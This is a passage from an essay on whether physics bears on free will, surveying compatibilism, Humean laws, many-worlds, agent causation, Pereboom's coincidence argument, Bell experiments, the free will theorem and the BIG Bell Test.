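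Even after the repair, compatibilists can still reply that Alice was able to have tea, because there was tea in the jar and she would have had it if she had wanted it. Under determinism, some earlier event or law would then have been slightly different, but this doesn't mean that she can change the past or break a law. Incompatibilists answer that an ability Alice could use only if the world had been different in 1900 is not an ability. The two sides can agree on the physics, because they disagree about what "able" means.

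Allori and Bricmont state the problem in terms of control: we act freely only if we control our actions, and if determinism is true we don't. A compatibilist will deny the second claim, because on their view controlling an action means having one's own desires, beliefs and intentions cause it. A complete physical record of Alice's brain might show which states caused her hand to move, and both sides could accept that record while still disagreeing about whether she controlled the movement.

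### Laws as summaries

The remaining premise, that the laws are not up to Alice, depends on what a law of nature is. Esfeld rejects the common picture of laws as something that makes particles move as they do. He thinks that without this picture, determinism is no threat to free will.

A friend who has watched Alice for years might describe her mornings with the rule "coffee on weekdays, tea at weekends". The friend can use the rule to predict what Alice will drink on Tuesday, but the rule doesn't make her drink it. It is true because of what she drinks. Esfeld thinks the laws of physics relate to particles in the same way. On his view, the physical world consists of point particles, the distances between them and the changes in those distances. A law is the simplest and most informative summary of all these changes over the history of the universe. Philosophers call this kind of view Humean,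 after David Hume. Esfeld calls his version "Super-Humeanism" because he treats masses, fields and wavefunctions as parts of the summary too.

Esfeld argues for this with Molière's joke about explaining why opium puts people to sleep by saying that it has a "dormitive virtue". That explanation is empty because a dormitive virtue is just whatever puts people to sleep. Esfeld thinks we do no better when we say that bodies attract each other *because* they have mass, since physicists define mass by the way bodies move. He also points out that deterministic laws work in both directions. The laws and the present state of the world entail the past, but nobody thinks the laws bring the past about. So the fact that they also entail the future is no evidence that the laws bring the future about.

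Esfeld could reply to van Inwagen that the laws are partly up to Alice, because her movements are among the facts that the laws summarise. He admits that this would be hard to believe, since it would mean that the laws of nature would have been different if she had had tea, so he looks to the past instead. To use the laws, a physicist needs initial values for quantities such as the wavefunction of the universe. If these values are part of the summary, they depend on everything that ever happens, including Alice's breakfast. If she had had tea, the best summary would have kept the Schrödinger equation and started from a slightly different wavefunction. The premise that the past is not up to Alice is then ambiguous, because the positions of the particles in 1900 are not up to her, but the right wavefunction for 1900 depends partly on what she does now.

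This is clever, but Esfeld doesn't show that a slight change to the initial wavefunction would always be enough. The new wavefunction would have to fit all the particle motions up to this morning, put tea in Alice's cup, and give a summary as simple as the old one. Such a wavefunction may always exist.

The larger problem with Esfeld's view is that it doesn't explain why there are any regularities to summarise. If nothing holds particles to a pattern, it is extraordinary that they have all kept to one for billions of years, and it is hard to say why we should expect them to do so tomorrow. Esfeld accepts that the regularities go unexplained and says that scientific understanding ends at the basic patterns. He would add that saying "the laws make them do it" only names the mystery. Many philosophers will think that laws which govern do explain something, and that removing one argument against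 free will is not a good enough reason to give them up.

Esfeld's view also doesn't show that anyone is free. If the laws don't force Alice's hand to move, they don't force a stone to fall either, and nobody thinks the stone is free. He writes about bodily movements that express our intentions, but we can't tell from a list of particles and distances which movements those are. He recognises this, and says that if we can't define minds by what they do, we'll have to count them as a further basic ingredient of the world.

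No experiment could tell us whether laws govern what happens or only summarise it, because the particles move the same way in either case. So even a physicist who had proved determinism would need a metaphysical assumption about laws to conclude that Alice is not free. This supports Stoica's claim that physics alone proves no position on free will. It gives less support to his claim that the added assumptions come from inner experience. The idea that something is up to us may well come from our experience of choosing, but the idea that laws make things happen doesn't obviously come from there.

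### Many-worlds as a test case

Many-worlds might seem to threaten free will more than other deterministic theories do, and Gisin thinks it rules free will out. He objects to more than its determinism. Under Newton's physics, he writes, people could still believe with Descartes that the will acts on the body through the pineal gland, because Newton never claimed that his physics was complete. In many-worlds, one wavefunction includes everything, which leaves no place outside physics from which the will could act.

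Gisin treats an inner experience, his certainty that he is free, as evidence against many-worlds. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the mathematical description of a single world in many-worlds matches that of the only world in a collapse theory, so we should expect life to feel the same in both. In that case, Gisin would be just as certain of his freedom in a many-worlds universe. His certainty can count against many-worlds only if he has some reason to think it is more reliable than this suggests.

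Stoica answers the objection from determinism by asking whether Alice would be any freer if chance sometimes interrupted her decisions. It seems better for her decisions to depend on how she is now. This is a good answer for a compatibilist, but a libertarian will say that Alice needs something that neither chance nor determinism provides.

Gisin's objection that every choice happens is partly a misunderstanding, because a choice with zero amplitude, such as tea when Alice wants only coffee, happens in no world. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, how often the world splits outside laboratories is a difficult open question in physics, so we don't know how often ordinary decisions split it. The entry also notes that not every situation can lead to many worlds of sizeable weight, because if every situation did, we couldn't predict the near future. If Alice's brain is reliable and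 she much prefers coffee, nearly all the weight may go to worlds where she chooses coffee.

When Alice does split, Stoica adds, examining the tea-drinker's brain would reveal no signs that she had wanted coffee instead. He even thinks she has more freedom than in a single world, because she gets both drinks. He acknowledges that each Alice enjoys only one, and briefly considers a "super-mind" that spans the branches, but admits this may be too wild.

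Stoica makes a better point about libertarians, who say that Alice could have had tea. He asks what this possibility is supposed to be, given that things either exist or don't, and notes that in many-worlds the tea really exists, in another branch. But this is probably not the alternative libertarians want. They want it to be up to Alice *which* drink she has. In many-worlds she has both, and the starting state and the Hamiltonian determine the weight of each branch.

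Gisin's weakest objection is that entanglement leaves no room for creativity. Stoica replies that the extra entanglement in many-worlds is between a measured system and its surroundings across the whole wavefunction, and that any one world contains exactly as much entanglement as in ordinary quantum mechanics. If Leonardo could paint the *Mona Lisa* in an ordinary quantum world, he could also paint it in a branch. Leonardo and Shakespeare also trained for years, so their work depended very little on chance, and the branches in which Shakespeare writes well by accident have very little weight. Bohmian mechanics has as much entanglement as many-worlds, so if Gisin's objection worked, it would count against that theory too.

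The philosopher David Baker raises a more serious objection. David Wallace, a leading defender of many-worlds, has argued that it creates no problem for free will beyond the familiar one about determinism. In *Free Will in the Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2022), Baker replies that it does create a further problem for "deep self" compatibilists, who think we act freely when our actions come from our most central character traits. On this view, a kleptomaniac who steals does what she wants but isn't free, because the want doesn't express who she really is.

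Suppose Alice is thoroughly honest and finds the last of her flatmate's coffee in the cupboard. If her decision splits the world, one Alice leaves the coffee and another takes it. Both had the same character up to the split, so it is hard to see how the first Alice's restraint came from her honesty when an equally honest Alice was certain to take the coffee.

A defender of many-worlds can say that Alice's honesty is reflected in the weights of the branches. Perhaps the branch where she takes the coffee has a thousandth of the total weight, and would have had half if she were less honest. Honesty is no guarantee in a single world with chance either, since an honest person there might still have one chance in a thousand of stealing. But in that single world the theft probably never happens, whereas in many-worlds it certainly does. The defender's reply works only if we can treat a branch's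 weight as we would treat a probability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explaining how there can be probabilities when every outcome occurs is arguably the most serious difficulty for many-worlds. It answers that we should care about our future selves in proportion to the weights of their worlds. This answer does not follow from the Schrödinger equation alone, because it rests on a postulate about how we should set our expectations.

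Baker's problem is real, but it comes from combining the physics with a particular account of freedom. A compatibilist who asks only that Alice's choice respond to reasons could accept many-worlds without worrying about the other Alice, as long as most of the weight was on branches where Alice does what her reasons favor.

### Choices that fill in the past

Stoica's most ambitious answer to Gisin is to propose that Alice's choices fill in blanks in the initial state of the universe. This is possible because the laws work both forwards and backwards in time. Suppose the two particles started at rest, but nothing had settled how far apart they were. If something now settles that they are 9.97 metres apart after a tenth of a second, the law implies that they started ten metres apart. Stoica thinks Alice's choice could work in the same way, on a much larger scale. In many-worlds, her choice could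 remove the tea branch by ensuring that it never had any amplitude. Stoica likes that this combines libertarian and compatibilist free will, since Alice chooses freely and also finds that she had wanted coffee all along.

Stoica reports a related argument by the philosopher Carl Hoefer, who in 2002 defended what he called freedom "from the inside out" in a world that obeys classical relativity. Gisin himself used a similar approach in 2021 to make Bohmian mechanics indeterministic. An exact real number has infinitely many decimal places and so contains infinite information, but Gisin thinks nothing physical can. A particle's position would then have only finitely many definite digits at any moment, and more would become definite over time. Stoica reasonably replies that if this approach is available in Bohmian mechanics, it is also available in many-worlds.

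There is no evidence that any of this happens. Only details that no observation has yet revealed can be blank. When a physicist observes one, she finds a definite value that fits the rest of the past, just as she would if the value had been there all along. Gisin's missing digits are also out of reach, because no instrument measures to infinitely many decimal places. Stoica himself says that the same mathematics allows two descriptions, one in which the initial state was complete from the start and happened to suit every later measurement, and one in which later events help to determine earlier ones.

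The equations also don't specify who or what sets a value they leave open. Alice could set it, or it could turn up by chance. Chisholm already had this difficulty in distinguishing an agent's act from an event that just happens.

Stoica has a mathematical result that he thinks helps a little. He has shown that the initial state of the universe must have been much more special than physicists usually assume. Possible quantum states with false records of the past vastly outnumber those with reliable records. So nobody could have built a working measuring device unless the initial state included strong correlations between each particle and the rest of the universe. But an unusual initial state could have been complete from the beginning, and the result gives us no reason to think that anybody chose it later.

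Part of this subject may be open to experiment. According to Stoica, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson builds on the idea of open initial conditions. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), Aaronson asks whether anyone could build a machine that predicts what Alice will do as well as physicists predict the decay of a radioactive atom, by giving accurate probabilities. He uses "weak compatibilism" for the view that Alice can be free in a universe governed by impersonal laws, though perhaps not in one where such a machine is possible. A strong compatibilist thinks she could be free even then. Aaronson accepts only the weak version, so if engineers built the machine and it worked, he would have to conclude that Alice was not free.

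## Whether chance in physics can be told from an agent's act

Suppose determinism is false, and whether Alice had coffee this morning depended on a brain event that nothing earlier determined. On Chisholm's view, she was free only if she caused that event herself, so he had to explain how her causing it differs from its just happening.

The difference between Alice causing the brain event and its happening by chance can't be an act of will, because that would be another event, and the brain event would then have an event as its cause after all. The brain event also looks the same in both cases. So Chisholm answered that Alice caused it in one case and nobody did in the other. She didn't do anything in order to cause it. A man who picks up a staff also moves air particles and the staff's shadow, perhaps without knowing it. In the same way, Alice makes the brain event happen in reaching for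 the coffee, though she does nothing *to* her brain.

Chisholm expected readers to ask what "Alice caused it" adds to "it happened". He replied that everybody who believes in causes faces the same problem, because it is just as hard to say what "the flood caused the dam to break" adds to "there was a flood and then the dam broke".

Stoica calls this a mere *tu quoque*, a reply that turns a criticism back on the critic. He agrees that compatibilists also have the problem, but he thinks this only shows that physics works without agents of either kind, just as Laplace told Napoleon that he had no need of God as a hypothesis. He asks how an experimenter who knew every detail of the microphysics could find out whether a wavefunction collapsed by itself or Alice made it collapse.

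Stoica is right that the reply is inadequate, as the dam helps to show. Engineers may not be able to say what causation is, but they can compare similar dams with and without floods. To test Alice in the same way, an experimenter would need two kitchens in which all the same events happen but Alice causes the event in only one. Nobody could arrange this, because on Chisholm's view her causing the event is not a further event that anyone could add or remove.

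### Ten thousand mornings

Repeating the experiment doesn't help either. Suppose one quantum event in Alice's brain decides between coffee and tea, her brain starts every morning in the same quantum state, and the Born rule gives coffee a probability of 0.6. No real brain is this simple, but the simplification makes the test as clean as possible. Over 10,000 mornings, we should expect about 6,000 coffees. The standard deviation, which measures how far such counts typically fall from the expected number, is the square root of 10,000 × 0.6 × 0.4, or about 49.

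If 6,010 of Alice's 10,000 drinks are coffee, the count is a fifth of a standard deviation above what we expected, so it fits chance very well. It also fits the hypothesis that she chose freely every morning. The list of drinks could be the same in either case.

According to *The hard problem and the measurement problem* (2020), an agent's actions can be truly free from her own perspective, within the limits of the Born rule, while other people can describe them only as quantum randomness. This view is consistent, but it means that all the evidence for her freedom has to come from her inner experience.

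If Alice has coffee 6,500 times, the count is more than ten standard deviations above the expected number. The probability of a count at least that high by chance is less than one in a trillion trillion, so physicists would have to conclude that the Born rule, which gives a probability of 0.6, had failed in her brain. *Quantum randomness and free will* (2010) proposes a model in which free will would produce deviations of this kind and would also, in general, violate the conservation of energy.

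But a physicist could describe the deviation without mentioning an agent. She could write a new law under which brains in this state lead to coffee with probability 0.65. If the extra coffees came only on mornings when Alice had work to finish, the physicist could add a term for the corresponding brain state. If no rule fit the remaining deviation, she would call it random. She would have discovered something extraordinary about brains, but the libertarian would still have to argue that Alice caused the deviation.

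There is also reason to doubt that anyone will find 6,500 coffees. *How Free Will Could Will* (2012) cites an argument that the Born rule follows from the ban on signals that would violate causality. Suppose Alice and a distant friend share pairs of entangled particles whose measurement results always match. If Alice could shift her results from 50:50 to 65:35, her friend's results would shift too, and she could use this to send messages faster than light.

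### Loewer's argument

The philosopher Barry Loewer argued in 1996 that ordinary quantum chance leaves Alice no more freedom than determinism does. If he is right, a libertarian can't rely on chance that follows the Born rule to make her free. *Quantum Mechanics and Libertarian Free Will*, an honours thesis by Covington (2002), presents his argument and reconstructs it step by step.

Loewer assumes that the laws of physics are complete and give every possible event an objective chance, as they do in GRW. He also assumes a principle about causes: whatever causes a chancy event does so by altering the chance of that event, or of something in the chain that leads to it. In Covington's example, a machine emits electrons and a detector finds half of them "spin-up". Pressing the machine's button is a cause of a spin-up reading because it raises the chance of one from 0 to 0.5. Applied to Alice,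 the argument goes like this:

1. Alice can influence whether she chooses coffee only by altering the chance of that choice beforehand.
2. The earlier state of the world and the laws fix that chance, so she would have to influence the earlier state.
3. She could influence that state only by altering *its* chance, which a still earlier state fixed.
4. If we keep going back, we reach a time before Alice was born, when she couldn't influence anything.
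5. So Alice cannot influence her choices.

This is van Inwagen's argument with chances in place of certainties. Covington points out that it has the same weakness, because it needs the premise about consequences that the untossed coin refutes. He shows that a repaired version is valid but proves only that nobody has a choice about the chances that future events had at some early time. In 1900 there was presumably some minute chance that Alice would have coffee this morning, and she had no say over it. But under GRW the chance has changed with every collapse since then, and by breakfast it was 0.6. The fact that she had no say over the chance in 1900 doesn't imply that she had no say this morning.

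Loewer needs his principle about causes to fill this gap, and Chisholm would reject it. On Chisholm's view, Alice settles which of the two drinks she has without altering the 0.6 chance. This is a consistent reply to Loewer's argument, but the principle also describes how we recognise chancy causes. We know that the button matters because the readings change when someone presses it. If Alice can cause her coffee without altering its chance, nobody can detect her influence in that way.

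Libertarians such as Kane can accept the principle, since on their view Alice's wants and reasons might raise the chance of coffee from, say, 0.1 to 0.6. Pereboom, in *Responsibility, Agency, and the Disappearing Agent Objection*, argues that on this view nobody settles what happens. He imagines a woman whose moral motives favour one option as strongly as her self-interest favours the other, and all the events that could cause her decision leave the two options equally likely. If only events cause anything, nothing settles which decision she makes, so she doesn't settle it either.

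Mark Balaguer, who defends a view of this kind, considers a thought experiment in which God rolls back the universe and replays an evenly balanced decision a hundred times. We should expect about fifty decisions each way, which makes each one look like luck. Balaguer replies that in every replay the person does the choosing, consciously and on purpose, and that nobody could have more control over such a choice. Pereboom answers that for these libertarians control has to consist in what causes the decision, and the causes here don't settle which decision occurs. If he is right, a libertarian who wants Alice to settle which decision she makes has to go back to something like Chisholm's view.

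### Pereboom's wild coincidence

Pereboom accepts that a view like Chisholm's is coherent, but he thinks our best scientific theories make it very unlikely. Runyan quotes his argument and disputes it in *Agent-causal libertarianism, statistical neural laws and wild coincidences*. Pereboom considers a large number of possible actions, each with a physical component that has a probability of 0.32. If the statistical laws are correct, people will almost certainly perform close to 32 per cent of these actions. But a free agent is a separate cause, who can refuse every time however strongly her reasons incline her to act. If free agents chose these actions close to 32 per cent of the time, this would be "a match of frequencies without an explanation".

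By chance, the probability of exactly 6,010 coffees is about 1 in 125. If Alice's choices had nothing to do with the physical odds, so that every total from 0 to 10,000 was equally likely, the probability would be 1 in 10,001. The count would then favour chance over free agency by about 80 to 1. It is neutral only if her choices somehow follow the odds, and Pereboom objects that libertarians can't explain why her choices would do so.

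Runyan replies that the odds change with what people do. He imagines Ellie, who has a 0.32 probability of raising her hand on each of 100 occasions in class. Her behaviour would fit the odds if she raised it between 25 and 39 times. If she raises it three times in a row, her motivation may fall, and the odds will fall with it. Her own actions would then help explain why she stays close to the expected total. Runyan concludes that nobody has shown that one fixed probability applies to a person's choices over many occasions.

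That may be true, but Pereboom's argument doesn't need a fixed probability. Suppose the physics gives coffee a probability of 0.7 on mornings after tea and 0.5 on mornings after coffee. A physicist could add up each morning's probability and compare the total with the number of coffees. If Alice settles each choice independently of that morning's probability, a close match is still a coincidence. The share of possible totals open to Ellie also shrinks as the trials increase. By Runyan's standard, Alice's 10,000 mornings would have to produce between about 5,920 and 6,080 coffees, which is less than 2 per cent of the possible totals.

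Another reply, which Runyan credits to Jordan Baker (not the David Baker who wrote about many-worlds), is that the odds already account for the agent. On this view, it is a law of nature that Alice and her reasons together produce her choice, so the 0.6 is the probability that Alice will settle on coffee. This removes the coincidence, but also means that taking Alice out of the theory would change none of its predictions. She would then be the kind of metaphysical assumption that Stoica describes.

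Müller (2023), in *Taming Pereboom's Wild Coincidences*, argues that Pereboom's conclusion holds if the laws are deterministic but fails if they are statistical. One reason to think so is that statistical laws don't prescribe the order in which things happen. Masi (2024), in *Quantum Indeterminacy and Libertarian Panpsychism*, develops this idea with a computer simulation of 20,000 photons passing through two slits, in which each photon can move a dot on a screen depending on where it lands. About 24 per cent of the photons move the dot left, 24 per cent right, 17 per cent up and 17 per cent down, and the rest do nothing. Shuffling the order of the photons changes the dot's route but not how many photons land in each place, so the dot always finishes at the same point. Masi kept shuffling until the dot passed through a target he had chosen, which it did at step 10,091. He concludes that an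 agent who controlled the order could pursue a goal without changing the probabilities.

This works only if the order is unrelated to anything else we could record. Suppose Alice has coffee after bad nights and tea after good ones, and six nights in ten are bad. Over 10,000 mornings she will have about 6,000 coffees, as predicted. But someone who also recorded how she slept would find coffee on all 6,000 mornings after bad nights, where the Born rule predicted 3,600. (If sleeping badly changed her quantum state enough to make coffee certain, the Born rule would predict all 6,000, and she would have no order left to choose.) People usually choose for reasons, and reasons are related to things like sleep. So Masi's agent could avoid detection only by choosing in a way that looked unrelated to her reasons.

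A libertarian can also accept that free choices don't match the odds. According to Conscience and Consciousness' *Does Quantum Mechanics allow for Free Will?* (2020), objective probabilities constrain our choices as much as deterministic laws do, unless the Born rule holds only when no other cause is acting. In that case, Alice breaks no law by having 6,500 coffees, whatever the odds, because the rule doesn't cover cases where she intervenes. Goff argues in *Panpsychism and Free Will* that agent causation at the level of the smallest things is coherent and consistent with what we observe. This is probably the most honest reply to Pereboom, because it lets agents make a detectable difference. But nobody has detected one, and if someone did, a new law that doesn't mention agents could describe it.

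### Many quantum states for one choice

The most recent attempt to avoid these problems is by the philosopher of physics Ruth Kastner. In *The Born Rule and Free Will* (2016), she argued that a free agent's choices need not be lawless. Her *Agent Choice via Quantum Flux in Living Systems* (2026) proposes a model of how living things could make real choices while every quantum measurement inside them obeys the Born rule. She wants to refute the claim that organisms are "slaves to the Born rule", a phrase from the philosopher Theodore Sider.

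Critics of quantum free will tend to treat a choice between two options as a single measurement with two outcomes, like the event in Alice's brain, which Kastner thinks is a mistake. Her example is a bacterium that can move left or right. It takes a long time to choose by quantum standards, and its molecules keep changing as it does. Many different quantum states could therefore count as the bacterium being ready to choose, and many different measurements could carry out the choice. She compares this to a gas, which stays at the same temperature and volume while its molecules constantly rearrange.

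Kastner's simplest version has three molecules, three "ready" states that each can be in, and three directions in which the cell can measure a molecule's spin. If the result is "up" in any direction, the bacterium goes right, and if it is "down", the bacterium goes left. When food arrives from the right, it puts one of the molecules into a ready state. The cell then measures that molecule's spin, say along the first direction. No law determines the result, and Kastner thinks this leaves the bacterium free to bring about "up" by an act of volition. Next time it may use another molecule, another state or another direction. She argues that the bacterium can go right again and again without violating the Born rule, because the rule gives probabilities for a particular state and a particular measurement.

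She acknowledges that a violation could become observable with so few molecules. There are only 27 combinations of molecule, state and direction, so the bacterium would soon have to repeat one. But a real cell has vastly more combinations and might never use the same one twice.

The model makes a violation harder to detect, but it doesn't prevent one. Suppose the bacterium goes right 100 times, using a new combination each time, and each measurement had an even chance of coming out "up". Quantum mechanics gives probabilities for a series of different measurements as well as for repetitions of the same one, and the probability of this series is about one in a million trillion trillion. Getting heads on a hundred different fair coins is as surprising as getting heads a hundred times in a row with one. If the food had instead put the molecules into states that made "up" very likely, the series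 would not be surprising, but then the Born rule would already account for the bacterium's going right.

The comparison with a gas supports the same conclusion. Physicists can reliably predict how a gas behaves because the probabilities of its many microscopic arrangements add up to probabilities for the whole. In the same way, the odds of going right are an average of the odds for all the measurements that could carry out the choice. So Kastner's model faces the same dilemma as Gambini's. Either the bacterium's choices match those odds and look like chance, or quantum mechanics is wrong about bacteria.

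Kastner's model also leaves Chisholm's problem unsolved, because nothing in it distinguishes a spin that the cell chose from a spin that came out "up" by chance. In a footnote she suggests that an undetermined outcome may require an act of volition, since otherwise there would be no sufficient reason for it. But this would apply to the decay of a uranium atom as much as to Alice's decision about coffee. She leaves other questions for later work, including how a cell senses the states of its molecules and how it carries out the measurements.

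### A machine that drinks tea

All of this assumes that the choices in question are undetermined. In *A deterministic model of the free will phenomenon*, first posted in 2005 and since revised, the physicist Mark Hadley argues that there is no evidence for indeterministic free will and that no conceivable test could distinguish a deterministic agent's decisions from an indeterministic agent's.

Hadley imagines a clockwork figure at a fairground that pours a cup of tea when someone inserts a coin, and then either drinks it or leaves it. The simplest version always drinks. A slightly more complicated one drinks every other time, with an exception every seventh time, and would be hard to predict for someone who couldn't see inside. With ten cogs, each with ten possible gear ratios, the mechanism could have ten billion internal states. Hadley then replaces the cogs with a quantum device that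 decides at random. An engineer could record its decisions and cut them into a wheel, and a clockwork figure with that wheel would make the same decisions. So nobody could tell from a list of decisions which kind of figure had produced it.

Hadley's argument works for tests that look only at decisions, but his claim that no test is conceivable goes too far, because someone could open the figure and look at the cogs. If scientists could examine Alice's brain and predict every drink correctly for years, they would have excellent evidence that chance played no important part in her choices. But a failure to predict her might mean only that they had missed part of the mechanism. Evidence for an undetermined choice would therefore be much harder to find than evidence against one, and it would be harder still to show that Alice, rather than chance, had settled it.

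He says quantum randomness looks like any other kind, with one exception. Experiments on pairs of entangled particles, measured far apart, can distinguish it from anything a classical mechanism could produce. He finds it inconceivable that the conditions these experiments need, such as high vacuum and very low temperatures, exist in our heads. Physicists who do these experiments usually assume that the settings of their instruments are free choices.

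## What physicists mean by free choice in Bell experiments

Physicists write about "free choice", and sometimes "free will", mostly when discussing Bell experiments. In these experiments, two people far apart each measure one of two entangled particles, choosing which measurement to make at the last moment. John Bell proved in 1964 that theories of a certain kind can't account for the results if the two choices are free. If "free" had its ordinary meaning here, physics would contain the idea of a choice after all, and Stoica's first step would be wrong.

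### A Bell experiment

Suppose Alice now works in a laboratory. She receives one particle of each entangled pair, and her distant colleague Bob receives the other. Alice points her instrument in one of two directions, *a* or *a′*, and Bob points his in direction *b* or *b′*. Each of them finds the particle's spin to be "up", which counts as +1, or "down", which counts as −1. After many pairs they compare notes. For each combination of settings, they multiply the two results for every pair and take the average, which physicists call the correlation, E. It is +1 if the results always match and −1 if they are always opposite. Then they combine the four correlations:

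S = E(*a′*, *b′*) + E(*a′*, *b*) + E(*a*, *b′*) − E(*a*, *b*)

Suppose each pair leaves the source with instructions that determine each particle's outcome at either setting, and that nothing at one end affects the other. Physicists call such instructions hidden variables and write them as λ. Every pair then has four outcomes, X and X′ for Alice's two settings and Y and Y′ for Bob's, and it contributes X′(Y′ + Y) + X(Y′ − Y) to S. Bob's two outcomes are either equal or opposite, so one bracket is zero and the other is +2 or −2. Every pair therefore contributes +2 or −2, and the average must lie between −2 and +2.

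For a suitable entangled pair, quantum mechanics predicts that E(*a*, *b*) = −cos(*a* − *b*). If the directions *a*, *b′*, *a′* and *b* are at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees, three of the correlations are about −0.71 and the fourth is +0.71, so S is about −2.83. This is the largest magnitude quantum mechanics allows. Experiments have found magnitudes above 2 since the 1970s, so the particles don't simply carry local instructions, unless something else in the argument is wrong. Bohmian mechanics is deterministic, but the argument doesn't rule it out because its particles affect one another at any distance.

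### The independence condition

The argument also needs an assumption about the settings. Alice and Bob can measure each pair at only one combination, so the four averages come from four different batches of pairs. The limit of 2 holds only if the batches are alike. In symbols:

p(λ | *a*, *b*) = p(λ)

The condition P(λ | *a*, *b*) = P(λ) means that a pair of particles is equally likely to have instructions λ whether or not we know that Alice chose setting *a* and Bob chose setting *b*. When this condition holds, the settings carry no information about the particles.

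Waegell and McQueen (2025), in *From statistical dependence to the space of possible superdeterministic theories*, explain the condition as a requirement of fair sampling. In 1936 the magazine *Literary Digest* polled 2.4 million American voters and predicted that Franklin Roosevelt would lose. He won by 62 per cent to 37. The prediction was wrong because the magazine had mostly polled wealthy people. In a Bell experiment, the pairs that Alice measures at setting *a* have to represent all the pairs, just as the people polled have to represent all voters.

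Bell called the settings "free variables". Abellán, Acín and colleagues (2018) explain in *Challenging local realism with human choices* that this use of "free" comes more from mathematics than from philosophy. A free variable is one whose value somebody supplies from outside a theory, while the others are calculated from the theory. Bell did think that human choices would qualify. When other physicists objected to his mention of free will, he answered that free variables give some leverage to "free willed experimenters", if one may refer to "such hypothetical metaphysical entities". Like Stoica, he thus treated free will as metaphysical.

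The condition can hold even if nobody has free will. Alice could choose her settings from the last digits in an old telephone directory. The directory determines every setting, but nobody would expect the digits to match the particles' instructions. In *Constraints on determinism*, Cator and Landsman (2014) make this precise with a deterministic theory in which the state of the world determines both the settings and the results. They then separately assume that the settings are independent of the particles' variables, and call this assumption "Freedom". The condition can also fail even if people have free will. As Abellán and colleagues point out, Alice might choose with complete freedom and her choice might then affect the particles.

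So the free-choice condition does not require or guarantee free will. It concerns how often certain arrangements of matter occur together, and Stoica's first step still holds.

### The free will theorem

The mathematicians Conway and Kochen (2006), in *The Free Will Theorem*, made a more startling claim. If any experimenter has even a little free will, they argued, then so do elementary particles. The later version of the theorem, which Conway and Kochen (2008), in *The Strong Free Will Theorem*, proved, has three assumptions:

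1. SPIN: for a "spin 1" particle, measuring the square of the spin in three perpendicular directions always gives two 1s and a 0, in some order.
2. TWIN: physicists can prepare two such particles so that measurements in the same direction always give the same answer, however far apart the particles are.
3. MIN: if the two measurements are too far apart for light to pass between them in time, each experimenter can freely choose what to measure, and the other particle's response doesn't depend on that choice.

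The first two assumptions are predictions of quantum mechanics. The third draws on relativity. When light can't pass between two events, observers moving at different speeds can disagree about which came first, so for some observers an influence from one to the other would run backwards in time.

Suppose that the past determines how Bob's particle will respond. Then, before Bob picks a direction, there is already an answer, 0 or 1, for each of the 33 directions he might pick. By MIN, these answers don't depend on what Alice measures. By TWIN, her particle gives the same answers, and by SPIN, any three perpendicular directions must get two 1s and a 0. But Kochen and Ernst Specker found in the 1960s that some sets of directions can't be filled in this way. This set of 33 is one of them, so any choice of answers leaves three perpendicular directions that break the rule. Therefore the past doesn't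 determine the response.

Conway and Kochen call a choice free if it is "not a function of" what happened earlier. Their theorem shows that if the experimenters' choices of settings are free in this sense, so are the particles' responses. A uranium atom's decay is also free by this definition if nothing earlier determines when it happens. "Free" here means only "undetermined", so the theorem counts against determinism but does not help solve Chisholm's problem.

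Conway and Kochen suggested that the freedom of particles is the ultimate explanation of our own, and denied that this freedom is mere randomness. They argued that any random numbers a theory uses could have been drawn up in advance. The particle's response would then be a function of the past, which their free will theorem rules out.

Goldstein, Tausk and colleagues (2009) found the mistake in this argument in *What Does the Free Will Theorem Actually Prove?*. Alice can choose from 40 sets of directions and Bob from 33 directions, so there are 1,320 combinations, each with its own odds. If a list of random results for each combination existed in advance, a particle could use the right list only if both experimenters' choices affected that particle, which MIN forbids. Goldstein and colleagues also give examples of theories with chance that satisfy all three assumptions, so the particles'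 freedom may be just chance. They add that the conclusion was not new for theories without chance, because it already followed from Bell's work.

It is also odd to derive a contradiction by assuming that particles are deterministic and experimenters aren't. Conway and Kochen noticed this, and Cator and Landsman, who describe the result as almost circular, avoid the problem by replacing the experimenters' free will with independence. The theorem needs fewer assumptions than Bell's original because it doesn't use probabilities. When Cator and Landsman wrote in 2014, nobody had performed the experiment with spin 1 particles.

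Kochen (2022), in *On the Free Will Theorem*, concedes that the original theorem "could not refute a doubter of human free will". In his new proof, a computer calculates what a deterministic theory predicts for each of the 40 sets of directions. An experimenter presses keys in order until the screen shows a prediction that breaks the SPIN rule, then measures in those directions. The result must contradict the prediction. A computer could also press the keys, so this version does not depend on anyone's free will. It still assumes that the theory makes a prediction for every setting, including unused ones. An opponent could deny this and hold that the state of the particles allows only the setting actually used. The new proof therefore removes the assumption about the experimenter's will but still needs something like the independence condition.

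### A hundred thousand players

In most Bell experiments, random number generators choose the settings. But a generator is a physical device, and something in the distant past might have affected both it and the particles. Abellán and colleagues used people instead in the BIG Bell Test. About 100,000 volunteers played an online game in which they typed 0s and 1s as unpredictably as they could while a program tried to guess the next digit. The project collected 97,347,490 digits. On 30 November 2016, servers sent the digits to laboratories on five continents, where they controlled the settings in 13 experiments with photons, atoms and superconducting circuits.

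The players' digits were not very random. They typed 0 about 52 per cent of the time, and about 64 per cent of their digits differed from the one before, compared with 50 per cent for a fair coin. This doesn't matter much for the independence condition, which allows patterns in the settings as long as they are unrelated to the particles.

The experiments that measured S found values from 2.25 to 2.79. In Vienna, S was 2.639 with digits from the players and 2.643 with a quantum random number generator, a difference smaller than the uncertainty. In Munich the values were 2.427 and 2.413, which also agree.

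Abellán and colleagues conclude that if human will is free and nothing travels faster than light, some physical events are impossible to predict. This is correct, but the experiments give no evidence for either condition. They also write that the results strongly disagree with determinism, which is true only if no influence travels faster than light. Bohmian mechanics, which is deterministic and allows such influences, predicts the same results.

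The results show how far the independence condition would have to fail for a local theory to explain them. With two settings at each end there are four combinations, and each should come up about 25 per cent of the time. *Experimental test of measurement dependent local Bell inequality with human free will* (2018) describes the Shanghai experiment, in which physicists calculated that hidden variables would have had to constrain the players so strongly that, for some states of the particles, the chance of one combination fell to about 10 per cent or less. Nobody knows of a mechanism that could do this. But players on Earth can't choose quickly enough to rule out a signal from their choices to the particles (*Analysis of assumptions in BIG Bell Test experiments*, 2019). Abellán and colleagues argued instead that a signal was unlikely to have the right effect in many different laboratories at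 once.

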